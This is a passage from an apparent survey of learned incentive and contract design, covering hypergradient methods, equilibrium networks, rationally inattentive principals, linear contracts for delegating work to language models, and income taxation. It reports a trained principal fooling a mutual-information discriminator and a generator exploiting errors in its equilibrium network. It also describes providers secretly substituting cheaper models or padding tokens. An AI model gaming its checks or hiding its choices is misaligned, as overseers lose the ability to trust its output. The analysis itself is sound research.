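Suppose an agent's output equals its effort $e$, effort costs it $e^2/2$, and it keeps a share $s$ of the output. Its payoff, $se-e^2/2$, is highest at $e=s$. The principal keeps $(1-s)e$, which equals $(1-s)s$ when the agent chooses $e=s$. The principal therefore does best by setting $s=1/2$, and earns 1/4.

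At a share of 0.3, the direct effect of raising the share is −0.3, because the principal gives away more of the existing output. The effect through effort is +0.7, because effort rises one for one with the share and the principal keeps 70 percent of the extra output. The total is +0.4, so the principal should raise the share. A gradient that holds effort fixed includes only the direct effect, which is negative at every positive share. A principal who follows it keeps cutting the share until the agent does nothing and both earn zero.

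### Implicit differentiation

One way to find the missing term is to use the agent's own optimality condition. At a smooth optimum, a small change in behaviour has no first-order effect on the agent's payoff $u$, and this must still hold after the rules change. Garrido-Merchán gives the resulting formula:

$$\frac{dy^*}{dx}=-\big(\nabla^2_{yy}u\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{yx}u .$$

The Hessian matrix $\nabla^2_{yy}u$ measures how the agent's payoff curves around its optimum. The other matrix measures how the rules shift the agent's incentives. In the output-share example, the two matrices are −1 and 1, so $de/ds=1$.

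The principal needs to know the agent's payoff function, and the agent must have reached its optimum. The Hessian must also be invertible, which fails if the agent is indifferent between neighbouring policies. For a policy network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries.

Gradient ascent can miss the optimum even with an exact derivative if the agent's response jumps. In the earlier game, the principal does best by playing top and bottom with equal probability. If it plays top with probability $p$, it earns $3+p$ when $p$ is below one half and $1+p$ when $p$ is above. The derivative is 1 on both sides, so gradient ascent moves past the optimum and ends at $p=1$, where the principal earns 2 instead of 3.5.

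Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid both the Hessian and the need for a unique response. Their principal chooses payments and the agents' policies together, requiring each policy to earn its agent as much as a best response would. They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point when the agents' actions do not affect one another. As in the one-period model, the solution assumes that an indifferent agent makes the choice the principal prefers.

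### Differentiating through learning updates

If the principal knows how the agents learn, it can differentiate through their learning. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a replica of the agents' update step to calculate how a change in incentives would alter their next policies. The resulting meta-gradient does not require the agents to have reached an optimum, but it depends on how many updates the calculation covers.

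In the output-share example, suppose the agent learns by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1, so each update changes its effort by $0.1(s-e)$. After $K$ updates, raising the share by one unit has raised effort by $1-0.9^K$. If the principal always starts the calculation from the agent's current effort, it settles at the following shares:

| Updates covered | Estimated effect of share on effort | Final share | Principal's profit |
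|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.239 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Covering one update stops the share from falling to zero, but the principal still earns only a third of what it could.

*Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) differentiates through hundreds of updates for a large population of similar agents. In each update, the agents shift towards actions with higher Q-values, and they receive a small bonus for randomness. The population is treated as a continuum, so a single policy and the distribution of agents across states describe everyone. The error from this simplification shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of agents $N$ grows.

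The derivative through these updates approaches the true derivative of the equilibrium as the number of updates grows, provided that the updates converge for all nearby rules, the Q-values vary smoothly, and a change in policy affects the Q-values less strongly than the bonus for randomness does.

The usual method of differentiating through a long calculation stores every intermediate result. Corecco and colleagues store only some of them and recompute the rest. For an auction with 25 rounds, this cut memory use from 16,960 to 826 mebibytes. With 50 rounds, the usual method did not fit on one graphics processor, while theirs needed 1,076 mebibytes.

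Their method raised more revenue than gradient-free searches in three simulated auction settings. At the final designs, the agents could gain less and less by deviating as they learned, until the gain was small, so the updates approached an equilibrium. This result does not directly test the condition on the Q-values, which is hard to meet here because the randomness bonus had a weight of only 0.001.

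### Estimating the effect from observed behaviour

A principal often cannot see how the agents learn, so *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) estimates the hypergradient from samples of the agents' behaviour. Its method, hyper policy gradient descent (HPGD), works with any learning algorithm that brings the agents close enough to their optimum.

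HPGD assumes that each agent receives a bonus for randomness with weight $\lambda$, known as entropy regularisation. The agent's optimal policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\lambda)$. This policy is unique and changes smoothly with the rules, and its derivative needs no Hessian:

$$\frac{d\pi(a\mid s)}{dx}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial A(s,a)}{\partial x}.$$

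Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, meaning its Q-value minus the average Q-value in state $s$. If a change in the rules makes an action more attractive relative to the others, the agent chooses it more often.

A smaller weight $\lambda$ brings the principal's best payment closer to the one for an agent that optimises exactly, but it also narrows the range of starting payments from which the gradient is useful. In the work-or-shirk example, the best payment for an exact optimiser is 1. With $\lambda=0.05$, the best payment is about 1.105, and the gradient points towards it from any start above about 0.71. With $\lambda=0.01$, the best payment is about 1.045, but the gradient points towards it only from starts above about 0.93. From lower starts, the principal learns to pay nothing.

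After $T$ updates, the expected squared gradient under HPGD is of order $1/\sqrt T$ if the agents' policies become more accurate at a matching rate, so halving it takes about four times as many updates. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces this to about twice as many updates and four times as many samples in total, though some approximation errors remain no matter how long training lasts. Both results concern only stationary points.

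Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD on a grid of four rooms, where an agent walks to one of two goals. The principal can penalise certain moves to steer the agent through a marked cell, but penalties reduce the principal's score. In one setting, HPGD scored 0.91, compared with 0.58 for a method that computed the exact gradient from full knowledge of the agent's problem and 0.59 for a gradient-free method. The other two methods found penalties too small to redirect an agent heading for the goal whose route was farther away. The researchers suggest that noise in HPGD's estimates helped it escape this local optimum. Across all nine settings, however, the exact-gradient method scored higher than HPGD in five and lower in two.

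HPGD has to compare several actions from the same state, which is impractical when states rarely repeat. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The effect through the agent's behaviour is a covariance between an action's value to the principal and the change in its value to the agent. A covariance can be computed by subtracting the average from either factor. HPGD subtracts it from the agent's factor, while Kudo and colleagues subtract it from the principal's, so they need only ordinary records of play. They also extend the method to games in which the principal acts at every step.

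Both methods still require knowing what the agent is trying to maximise. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the agent's rewards from its behaviour. But different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent may walk down a corridor because it values the corridor or because it values the room at the end. Its behaviour is the same either way until the principal makes the corridor lead somewhere else, and the hypergradient depends on which of these the agent values.

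The principal's own changes to the environment help settle the question, because the agent has to respond to each one. Kusaka and colleagues prove that combining observations from sufficiently varied environments removes the bias if the reward is a linear function of known features. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as one given the true rewards.

### Selecting one equilibrium by maximum entropy

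With several agents, the game may have many equilibria, so the response may not be unique even if each agent's own choice is smooth. The usual equilibrium concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which agents choose independently and none gains by changing only its own choice. Nash equilibria are hard to compute, and they can appear or disappear as the principal changes the rules.

Deep Incentive Design (Thoma et al., March 2026) uses correlated equilibria instead. These are defined using a hypothetical mediator that draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each agent its own action. The distribution the mediator draws from is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by switching after seeing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents must decide whether to follow the recommendation before seeing it, which allows more distributions. Both conditions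 are linear in the probabilities, so the equilibria form a convex set with flat sides.

From this set, the method selects the unique distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one closest to choosing every combination of actions equally often. The method also lets agents forgo a gain of up to $\varepsilon=0.01$. This tolerance ensures that the selected equilibrium changes continuously with the rules and has a derivative almost everywhere. Without it, the set can shrink to a single point and the selected equilibrium can jump when the rules change.

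In the work-or-shirk example, which has a single agent, a payment of $1+d$ makes working worth $0.8d$ more to the agent than shirking. The tolerance lets the agent shirk with probability at most $0.01/(0.8d)$, and maximum entropy selects the highest probability allowed, up to one half. At a payment of exactly 1, the model therefore predicts that the agent works only half the time.

The best payment under this model is about 1.08, at which the agent works 84 percent of the time and the principal makes 0.37 in expectation. An agent that optimises exactly would always work for that payment, and the principal would make 0.43. The selection rule thus costs the principal 0.07 of the possible 0.50, but it keeps the payment above the jump, where the exact agent works.

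### The equilibrium network and the generator

Solving for the selected equilibrium and differentiating it exactly would be slow for large games. Thoma and colleagues train a neural network to do it, following earlier work by Luke Marris and co-authors. The network takes in the agents' payoffs and returns a non-negative weight for each possible deviation. For coarse correlated equilibria, the probability of a combination of actions $a$ is then

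$$\sigma(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\sum_p\sum_{a'}\alpha_p(a')\,\big[G_p(a',a_{-p})-G_p(a)\big]\Big),$$

where $\alpha_p(a')$ is the weight on agent $p$ switching to action $a'$, and the bracket is what the agent would gain by switching. Combinations that give agents a strong reason to deviate become less likely. The training loss depends only on the game and these weights, so training needs random games but no solved examples. The researchers trained one network for each type of equilibrium, for games with two players.

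They then froze these networks and trained a second one, the mechanism generator, which maps a description of a problem to incentives. For contracts, the description consists of the agents' costs, the outcome probabilities and the value of each outcome to the principal. The generator returns a payment to each agent for each outcome. These payments define a game, the equilibrium network predicts how agents will play it, and the principal's profit follows. The chain rule then runs backwards through all these steps:

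$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\sigma}\,\frac{d\sigma}{dG}\,\frac{dG}{d\theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $\mathcal L$ for the principal's loss. The equilibrium network supplies $d\sigma/dG$, which measures how the agents' behaviour changes with their payoffs. Relabelling the agents or their actions only relabels the generator's output, so one generator can handle games of different sizes.

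Contract training ran for two million steps, each with 64 random problems. Early in training, the generator could settle on paying nothing. To prevent this, the researchers at first did not charge the principal for its payments, then raised the charge to its full level over 500,000 steps.

### Contracts, target equilibria and machine scheduling

The contract problems had two agents with hidden effort and between two and ten outcomes. The baseline was to offer no payments.

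In the inverse-equilibrium task, the generator received a target distribution over the agents' actions and had to produce a game whose selected equilibrium matched it. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero for a perfect match. The baseline, a game whose equilibrium is uniform, scored 0.400.

In the scheduling task, each of two agents chose one of up to twelve machines for its job and wanted the job finished quickly. The designer could tax their choices to reduce the makespan, the time the busiest machine takes to finish. The baseline had no tax.

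The researchers scored each design twice, once with the equilibrium network used in training and once with an exact solver. They also improved each design with a local search of 400 trials for contracts and 4,000 for the other tasks.

| Task and score | Type of equilibrium | Equilibrium network | Exact solver | Exact solver after local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain in profit | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
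| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Target equilibrium: divergence | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| Scheduling: change in makespan | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.352 |
| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 | −0.050 | −0.077 |

The designs still beat the baselines on average when evaluated with the exact solver, but by much less than the equilibrium network predicted. For contracts with correlated equilibria, the gain was 80 percent smaller than predicted, and in 48 percent of those problems the principal would have done better to pay nothing. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to exploit errors in the equilibrium network, and they propose continuing to train that network on the games the generator produces.

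The local search raised the average gain for those contracts from 0.05 to 0.29, so the generator had missed large improvements close to its answers. The researchers do not report running the same search from a contract that pays nothing, so it is unclear how much the generator contributed to the final result. They also do not compare the contracts with the best possible ones, and they know of no existing algorithm for this multi-agent problem that they could have used.

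### Accurate gradients and real behaviour

The exact solver tests the network's predictions but not its derivatives, which the generator learns from. A network can predict accurately and still have the wrong derivatives. Adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 1, enough to reverse the gradient of 0.4 in the output-share example. Thoma and colleagues had no exact derivatives for comparison because these required too much computation. The gains over the baselines show that the derivatives were useful on average.

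The exact solver also assumes that agents play the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the principal pays each agent 1 if both cooperate, any mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection is a correlated equilibrium. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is the even mixture, so the solver predicts that the agents cooperate half the time. Agents without a shared signal would more likely settle on one of the two outcomes, so the payment would produce either full cooperation or none.

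Correlated equilibria have some support as a model of learning. Agents that use no-regret algorithms, which in the long run do at least as well as the best fixed action, approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. However, that result does not imply that they approach the maximum-entropy member of the set. Thoma and colleagues argue that choosing this member is cautious because it never assumes the equilibrium that is best for the principal, but it does not assume the worst one either.

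Unlike the Coin Game tests, the experiments did not include agents that learned to play the generated games. A linear program could check a finished contract with less computation by finding the principal's lowest profit in any correlated equilibrium, since the equilibrium conditions are linear. If that figure is close to the predicted profit, the principal will earn about the predicted profit or more, whichever of these equilibria the agents reach.

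## Learned wage schedules and output shares

In every model so far, the principal observes the outcome for free. Real employers spend time and money finding out what each worker produced, and they may do better to check less and pay everyone much the same. Holmström (1979) proved that any further evidence of the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if the evidence is free.

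*Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) trains a principal that is penalized for the information it uses. The method, rationally inattentive reinforcement learning (RIRL), draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people make mistakes because attention takes effort and they choose where to direct it.

### Putting a price on attention

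RIRL measures attention by mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If $o$ is what the principal could observe and $a$ is what it does, then

$$I(a;o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(a,o)}{p(a)\,p(o)}\right].$$

The ratio compares how often an action and an observation occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If pay never depends on output, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information $I$ is zero. The principal maximises profit minus $\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit.

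In the work-or-shirk example, the principal pays 1 after a good outcome and nothing after a bad one. The payment fully reveals the outcome, which carries 0.469 bits of information when the agent works. Subtracting $\lambda$ per bit of attention leaves a profit of $0.5-0.469\lambda$. Paying nothing requires no attention and earns 0.156, so the principal should stop using this contract once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.73.

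The principal could also keep the incentive but make the payment less informative, for example by replacing the payment of 1 with a one-in-ten chance of 10. An agent that cares only about its average payment will still work, and the principal still pays 0.9 on average, but the payment now carries only 0.014 bits of information. With such an agent, the principal could avoid almost the whole cost of attention. Mu and colleagues, however, assume a risk-averse agent, which would value the lottery less than a certain payment of 1.

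Exact mutual information is hard to compute in a large simulation because it requires the overall frequency of every observation and action. RIRL estimates it with a second network, the discriminator, which is trained on real pairs of observations and actions and on fake pairs made by shuffling the real ones. The discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a pair is real. If it is accurate and trained on equal numbers of real and fake pairs, $D/(1-D)$ equals the ratio in the formula. A pair with $D=0.8$ has a ratio of 4, or 2 bits, so the principal's reward for that step falls by $2\lambda$.

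When there are several streams of information, such as individual outputs and efforts, the principal turns each stream $m$ into a noisy summary $y^m$. It then acts on the summaries and on its memory $h$ of earlier steps. Each stream has its own price $\lambda_m$, and the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t,y_t\mid o_t,h_t)\,R_t\Big],\qquad R_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\Big(u_{t+k}-\sum_m\lambda_m\tilde I_{m,t+k}\Big).$$

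$u$ is profit and $\tilde I_m$ is the discriminator's estimate for stream $m$. This is the ordinary policy gradient with the cost of attention subtracted from the reward. Because it includes the summaries as well as the actions, training adjusts both what the principal looks at and what it pays.

A principal can exploit a discriminator that lacks relevant information. In early versions, the discriminator did not receive the principal's memory as input. The principal learned summaries that looked uninformative but, combined with its memory, still revealed the observation. Mu and colleagues fixed this by giving the discriminator the memory too. They also set its learning rate at five to ten times the principal's so it could keep up with changes in the policy.

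### One worker with noisy output

The first experiment has one agent and one period. The agent chooses an effort level $e$, and its output $z$ equals $e$ with probability 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is spread over the other output levels in proportion to $0.7^{|z-e|}$, so large errors are less likely than small ones. The principal sets the mean and the spread of the payment for each output level, and earns the output minus the payment.

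The agent's payoff is its utility from income minus its effort. Utility has constant relative risk aversion, with parameter $\rho=2$. This means that when pay doubles, the value of one more unit of pay falls to a quarter. The agent does not optimise exactly but follows a logistic rule:

$$\pi(e)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,U(e)\big),$$

where $U(e)$ is its expected payoff from effort $e$ under the schedule. The precision $\beta$ determines how reliably the agent picks the better option. If two effort levels differ in payoff by 0.5, the agent chooses the better one 4.5 times as often when $\beta=3$ and 12 times as often when $\beta=5$. This is the same rule that results from an entropy bonus with weight $1/\beta$. Later work found computational advantages in such agents: *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Behavioral Economics* shows that risk aversion and noisy choice together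 lead to equilibria that are tractable to compute in all matrix games and in Markov games with a fixed number of steps.

### The match with Mirrlees's wage formula

Mu and colleagues compared the learned wages with a formula that they take from Mirrlees (1976), in *The Optimal Structure of Incentives and Authority Within an Organization*:

$$w(z)=\max(Az+B,\ C)^{1/\rho}.$$

The shape of the wage schedule follows from a standard condition for optimal pay. Under this condition, $1/u'(w)$, the reciprocal of the marginal utility of pay, rises linearly with the evidence of effort that output provides. For this type of utility, $1/u'(w)=w^\rho$. If the noise in output is normally distributed, the evidence is linear in $z$, so $w^\rho=Az+B$, and the constant $C$ sets a floor on wages. With $\rho=2$, wages above the floor equal $\sqrt{Az+B}$.

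The researchers fitted $A$, $B$, $C$ and $\rho$ to the learned wages. The fit had an $r^2$ of at least 0.98 for every $\beta$ they tried, so the fitted curve accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation in wages. The estimate of $\rho$ tended to rise with $\beta$ and was close to the true value of 2 only for some values of $\beta$. At $\beta=5$, it was 2.19.

The high $r^2$ is weaker evidence than it looks, because four free parameters can fit many smooth, rising curves. If the wages for outputs 1 to 10 were exactly $\sqrt z$, a straight line (the formula with $\rho=1$) would fit them with an $r^2$ of 0.978, and the formula with $\rho=3$ and a suitable floor would reach 0.99. An $r^2$ of 0.98 therefore hardly distinguishes one value of $\rho$ from another.

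The estimate of $\rho$ is more informative. The formula assumes an agent that optimises exactly, which corresponds to infinite $\beta$. If the formula were exact for this model, the estimate should approach 2 as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=5$ the estimate is already above 2 and rising, which suggests that the formula is not exact here.

One likely reason is that the noise is not normally distributed. Suppose the principal wants an effort of 5 and worries that the agent will choose 4. Apart from a small correction at the ends of the scale, outputs of 6 and 8 are each 1.43 times as likely after an effort of 5 as after an effort of 4, so an output of 8 is no better evidence of effort than an output of 6. An output of 5 is the best evidence, because it is at least 2.3 times as likely after an effort of 5 as after an effort of 4. The ideal contract for an exact optimiser would therefore tend to pay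 most for an output of 5, whereas pay under Mirrlees's formula keeps rising with output. An agent that follows the logistic rule spreads its effort over several levels, which probably smooths the schedule and brings it closer to the formula.

The two models of attention also differ. The principal in Mirrlees's model chooses how noisily it observes output and bears a cost that depends on that choice, while RIRL penalizes mutual information. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Simulations Using Rationally Inattentive Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022), the journal version, claims only "approximately the same functional form" as the theory.

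The agents in this experiment did not learn. The program calculated their logistic response directly from each schedule, so the comparison tests the principal's training but not the problem of agents that adapt late. The logistic rule also removes the jumps in profit that make small underpayments costly when the agent optimises exactly. Because the response is known, a numerical search could find the best schedule when attention is free. Profit relative to that optimum would have been a stricter test than the shape of the curve.

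### What costly attention does to wages

As the attention penalty $\lambda$ increases, the learned wages become flatter and the principal's profit falls. The agent's precision makes little difference to wages when $\lambda$ is 0, but it matters more as $\lambda$ rises to 1 and then to 3. Wages flatten fastest for imprecise agents, who respond weakly to differences in pay. The principal therefore gains less from measuring their output carefully and stops doing so at a lower $\lambda$.

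The agent can be better off with an inattentive principal, and this tends to hold over a wider range of attention costs when the agent is more precise. The benefit eventually disappears as attention costs rise, because a completely inattentive principal does best to pay the agent nothing.

*Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) solves a related problem exactly. The principal sorts performance data into categories, pays one wage per category, and bears a cost that grows with the amount of information in the ratings. With one agent who either works or shirks, the principal does best by ranking the data by how strongly they indicate effort and dividing the ranking into a few grades, such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory".

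One of their worked examples shows why a few grades can be enough. The agent's utility is the square root of its wage, its disutility of effort is $c$, and the evidence of effort is uniformly distributed. Their formula implies that the lowest average wage that induces effort is $27c^2$ with two well-chosen grades, $25c^2$ with three, and $24c^2$ with unlimited detail. A third grade saves the principal $2c^2$, but all further detail saves only $c^2$ more, so a fine scale would be wasteful if information had even a modest cost.

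RIRL's wages flatten gradually instead of forming grades. This does not contradict Li and Yang, because RIRL allows random payments and their main model does not. Li and Yang exclude such payments on the grounds that ratings with irrelevant noise invite appeals and lawsuits. Their theory suggests a useful check that Mu and colleagues did not make, which is to replace the learned schedule with two or three flat wages and compare the profit after attention costs.

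### Mutual information or entropy

The entropy bonus for random choices resembles an attention cost because both discourage precise responses to observations. Mu and colleagues tested whether the bonus could replace the attention cost.

A principal can always pay nothing, which takes no attention, so its profit should never fall below what it earns with zero pay, however heavily attention is penalized. As $\lambda$ increased, profit approached this floor under the mutual information cost but soon fell below it under the entropy bonus.

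The two penalties compare the policy with different things. The entropy bonus pulls payments towards a fixed, uniform distribution, so a strong bonus makes the principal hand out large payments at random. Mutual information compares the payments for each output with the principal's average behaviour, so a constant wage incurs no penalty, whatever its level. A modeller who used entropy to represent an inattentive manager would therefore get one who overpays at random.

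### Teams of four

The second experiment has four agents and usually five steps. Each agent has one of five ability levels, drawn at random at the start of an episode and hidden from the principal. At each step, the principal sets an hourly wage for each agent, which then chooses its hours $h$ and its effort $e$. An agent of ability $\nu$ produces

$$z=h(\nu+e)$$

and earns its wage times its hours. Effort makes the hours more unpleasant but does not raise current income. It can still pay off, because extra output makes the agent look more able, and the principal pays able agents more.

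The principal sees the hours and the team's total output for free, but has to pay separate prices to observe individual outputs and efforts. The agents are trained networks, unlike in the one-period model, and share one policy that learns alongside the principal. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

The trained principal watched individual output most closely at the start of an episode, and more closely in longer episodes, where it could use what it learned about ability for more steps. When output was expensive to observe, it also tended to watch effort less closely, since effort is less useful for judging ability when output is uncertain.

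Making the two kinds of information expensive had almost opposite effects:

| | Individual output is costly to observe | Effort is costly to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Higher on average, with smaller gaps between abilities | Almost unchanged |
| Effort | No general increase reported | Rises at all ability levels |
| Agents' average payoff | Rises | Falls |
| Principal's profit | Falls | Rises |

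A principal that cannot tell which agents are able pays them all a similar and fairly generous wage. Mu and colleagues suggest this is because underpaying an able agent costs the principal more than overpaying a weak one. The least able agents gain, the most able lose, and payoffs become more equal overall.

When effort is hard to observe, agents compete to appear more able. Suppose two agents have abilities 1 and 2. If neither makes an effort, they produce 1 and 2 units per hour, and the principal can rank them. If the weaker agent adds an effort of 1, both produce 2 and look the same, which lowers the stronger agent's wage. The stronger agent can restore the difference by also adding 1, so that they produce 2 and 3. The principal then ranks and pays them as before, but both work harder. The effect disappears when individual output is also hard to observe, as we would expect if this explanation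 is right.

### Why the team results are not the best commitment

Mu and colleagues define the principal's problem as finding the best policy given that the agents respond optimally, which is a Stackelberg problem. Their results suggest that training did not solve it, because the principal made more profit when observing effort was expensive than when it was free. A principal that can observe effort for free could commit to ignoring that information. The agents would then face the same incentives as when observation is expensive, and the principal would get the extra output. The best commitment with free information must therefore earn at least as much as the policy learned with costly information, but the policy learned with free information earned less.

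The paper's explanation for the puzzle is that, within an episode, the principal gains from judging ability correctly and so has a reason to look at effort, as a player without commitment would. The training schedule makes this outcome likely because the principal and the agents learned together at the same rate, which can take away the principal's benefit from commitment.

The findings about teams are therefore best read as describing a manager that cannot commit to ignoring what it sees. That may make them realistic, but the researchers had no data on how real managers behave in such a setting. The game also has no exact benchmark, and the experiments do not measure how much the agents could gain by deviating. The direction of each effect is more credible than its size because the direction has a clear explanation.

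### Delegating to a language model that hides its choices

A user who delegates work to an AI system has a similar problem with hidden effort. Providers usually charge by the token (a short piece of text) or by subscription, as Dütting and colleagues note, so the user pays for computation rather than results. A provider paid per token earns more from long answers and can save money by secretly using a cheaper model.

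In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, published in August 2026, Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson study linear contracts, with the agent's share written $\alpha$. The agent makes two hidden choices: which of two language models to use and how many tokens $x$ to spend. The principal sees only the quality of the result, measured as the percentage of correct answers. For model $m$, quality is

$$q_m(x)=M_m\big(1-e^{-k_m(x-b_m)}\big)\quad\text{for } x\ge b_m,$$

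and zero below that. $M_m$ is the best accuracy the model can reach, $k_m$ is how quickly more tokens bring it there, and $b_m$ is the number of tokens it needs before it gets anything right.

The agent earns $\alpha q_m(x)-c_m x$, where $c_m$ is the cost per token. It keeps adding tokens until the next one costs as much as its share of the improvement. This gives an accuracy of $M_m(1-\tau_m/\alpha)$, where $\tau_m=c_m/(M_mk_m)$, and the principal's payoff is

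$$V_m(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,M_m\Big(1-\frac{\tau_m}{\alpha}\Big).$$

If the principal could choose the model, the best share would be $\sqrt{\tau_m}$. But the agent uses the better, more expensive model only when the share is high enough to make it worthwhile. When $\sqrt{\tau_m}$ for the better model is below this threshold, the principal has to raise the share to the threshold or accept the cheaper model.

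### Calibration with real models

Sreenivas and Larson measured the curves on two collections of test questions, one of which contained 2,962 math problems of medium difficulty. They let each model answer every question and recorded how many tokens it used, which gave its accuracy at every token budget. The fitted curves followed these measurements closely.

For one pair of Llama models, the smaller (1 billion parameters) levels off at 50 percent accuracy and the larger (3 billion) at 82 percent. The researchers set the larger model's cost per token at four times the smaller one's. With these values, an agent that responds exactly would behave as follows:

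| Share paid to agent | Model used | Accuracy (percent) | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Smaller | 43 | 37.2 |
| 0.35 | Smaller | 47 | 30.7 |
| 0.367 | Larger | 70 | 44.6 |
| 0.40 | Larger | 71 | 42.9 |
| 0.45 | Larger | 73 | 39.9 |

The best share is 0.367, exactly at the threshold. As in the work-or-shirk example, the optimum is next to a steep drop in the principal's payoff, which falls from 44.6 to 30.0 just below the threshold. Setting the share 0.03 too high lowers the payoff by less than 2. Token counts would be a poor guide to what the agent is doing, because it cuts its tokens from about 695 to 592 per question as it switches to the better model.

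For most pairs, the researchers chose the better model's cost so that a threshold would exist, and none of the costs are market prices. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the choice of model depends on the contract, but not how often the choice would depend on it in practice.

### How closely the learners matched the prediction

The agent learned first, by trial and error over 2,000 rounds. In each round, it received a random share, picked one of the two models and one of 21 token budgets, and answered 16 questions. It used a bandit algorithm, the kind of search that Zhu and colleagues use for linear contracts. Sreenivas and Larson sped up its learning by describing each share with the mathematical terms that appear in the theoretical solution. A simpler version without these terms showed similar trends but needed longer training.

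Across mathematics and general knowledge, ten pairs of models had a threshold within the possible range. The agent's learned threshold differed from the predicted one by up to 16 percent. In four other cases, the theory predicted that the agent should always use the same model, and the agent learned to do so.

The principal then searched over the 21 shares for 3,000 episodes against this finished agent. The paper graphs the chosen share for the Llama pair but doesn't give the number.

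The principal could not offer exactly the predicted threshold share of 0.367. If the 21 shares were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the nearest options were 0.35, which is below the threshold, and 0.40. The trained agent also switched late, at a share of about 0.41, so the principal may have needed to offer 0.45. Its best available choice was therefore 0.03 to 0.08 above the prediction, which lowered its payoff by about 2 to 5 points. A finer list of shares around the threshold would have tested the theory more precisely.

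The match is encouraging, but every experiment used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The prediction also relied on curves from the same question sets that the agent and the principal then learned on. The result mainly shows that a simple search can find a good share when the agent's behaviour is stable and there is only one number to choose.

### Agents that switch gradually, and contracts with a target

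The researchers also let larger language models make the agent's choices. They gave each model the prices, its goal and a record of its last 20 decisions, but no theory. All three models chose the better option more often as the share rose, but they switched less sharply than the bandit algorithm and used fewer tokens than they should have. Such an agent would sometimes choose the cheaper model when its share was right at the predicted threshold, so the principal might have to pay more to be safe.

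Language models can also play the principal. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and co-authors in which the models chose among contracts based on incentives, trust or bonuses. The models preferred enforceable incentives to trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the theoretical equilibrium.

A fixed payment for reaching a target accuracy, with nothing paid otherwise, may be a better contract than a share of output. The principal could use such a contract in Sreenivas and Larson's theoretical model because quality depends only on the agent's choices. For the Llama pair, a target of about 78 percent would require the larger model, and a payment just above the agent's cost of 16.1 would be enough. The principal would make almost 61.7 instead of 44.6.

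In practice, an agent with a true accuracy of 78 percent would often miss the target by chance on a batch of 16 questions, so the principal would have to check larger batches or lower the target. Eden Saig and co-authors designed threshold contracts of this kind for text generation that also work when the principal does not know the agent's costs.

Checking answers also costs something, but Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed checking cost doesn't change the best share as long as the principal checks every time and still makes a profit. If the principal could check only some of the work, it would have to decide how much information to buy, as in RIRL, and an agent that expected few checks might go back to the cheaper model.

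## Tax schedules learned in simulated economies

An income tax creates a similar incentive problem, with a government as the principal and workers as the agents. The government sees what each worker earns, but not their skill or hours. A surgeon who works one day a week may report the same income as a shop assistant who works six. If the government taxes high incomes heavily, skilled workers can avoid the tax by earning less, which leaves less to redistribute.

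James Mirrlees gave the optimal income tax problem its standard form in 1971. A worker with skill $\nu$ works $l$ hours and earns $z=\nu l$. The government sets a tax that depends only on income, and it shares the revenue among everyone. Each worker then chooses the hours that maximise their utility, which rises with after-tax income and falls with work. The government wants the tax schedule that maximises social welfare, a weighted sum of utilities in which poorer workers usually count for more.

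### Saez's formula

In 2001, Emmanuel Saez expressed the best schedule in terms of quantities that economists can try to measure. The argument considers a small rise in the marginal tax rate, the share that the government takes from the next unit of income, within a narrow band around income $z$. Everyone who earns more than $z$ pays slightly more tax, which the government redistributes. People inside the band keep less of each extra unit they earn, so they work less and pay less tax. Their own welfare barely changes when they cut their hours, because they had already chosen the hours that suited them best. At the best schedule, the gain from redistribution equals the loss of revenue, which gives

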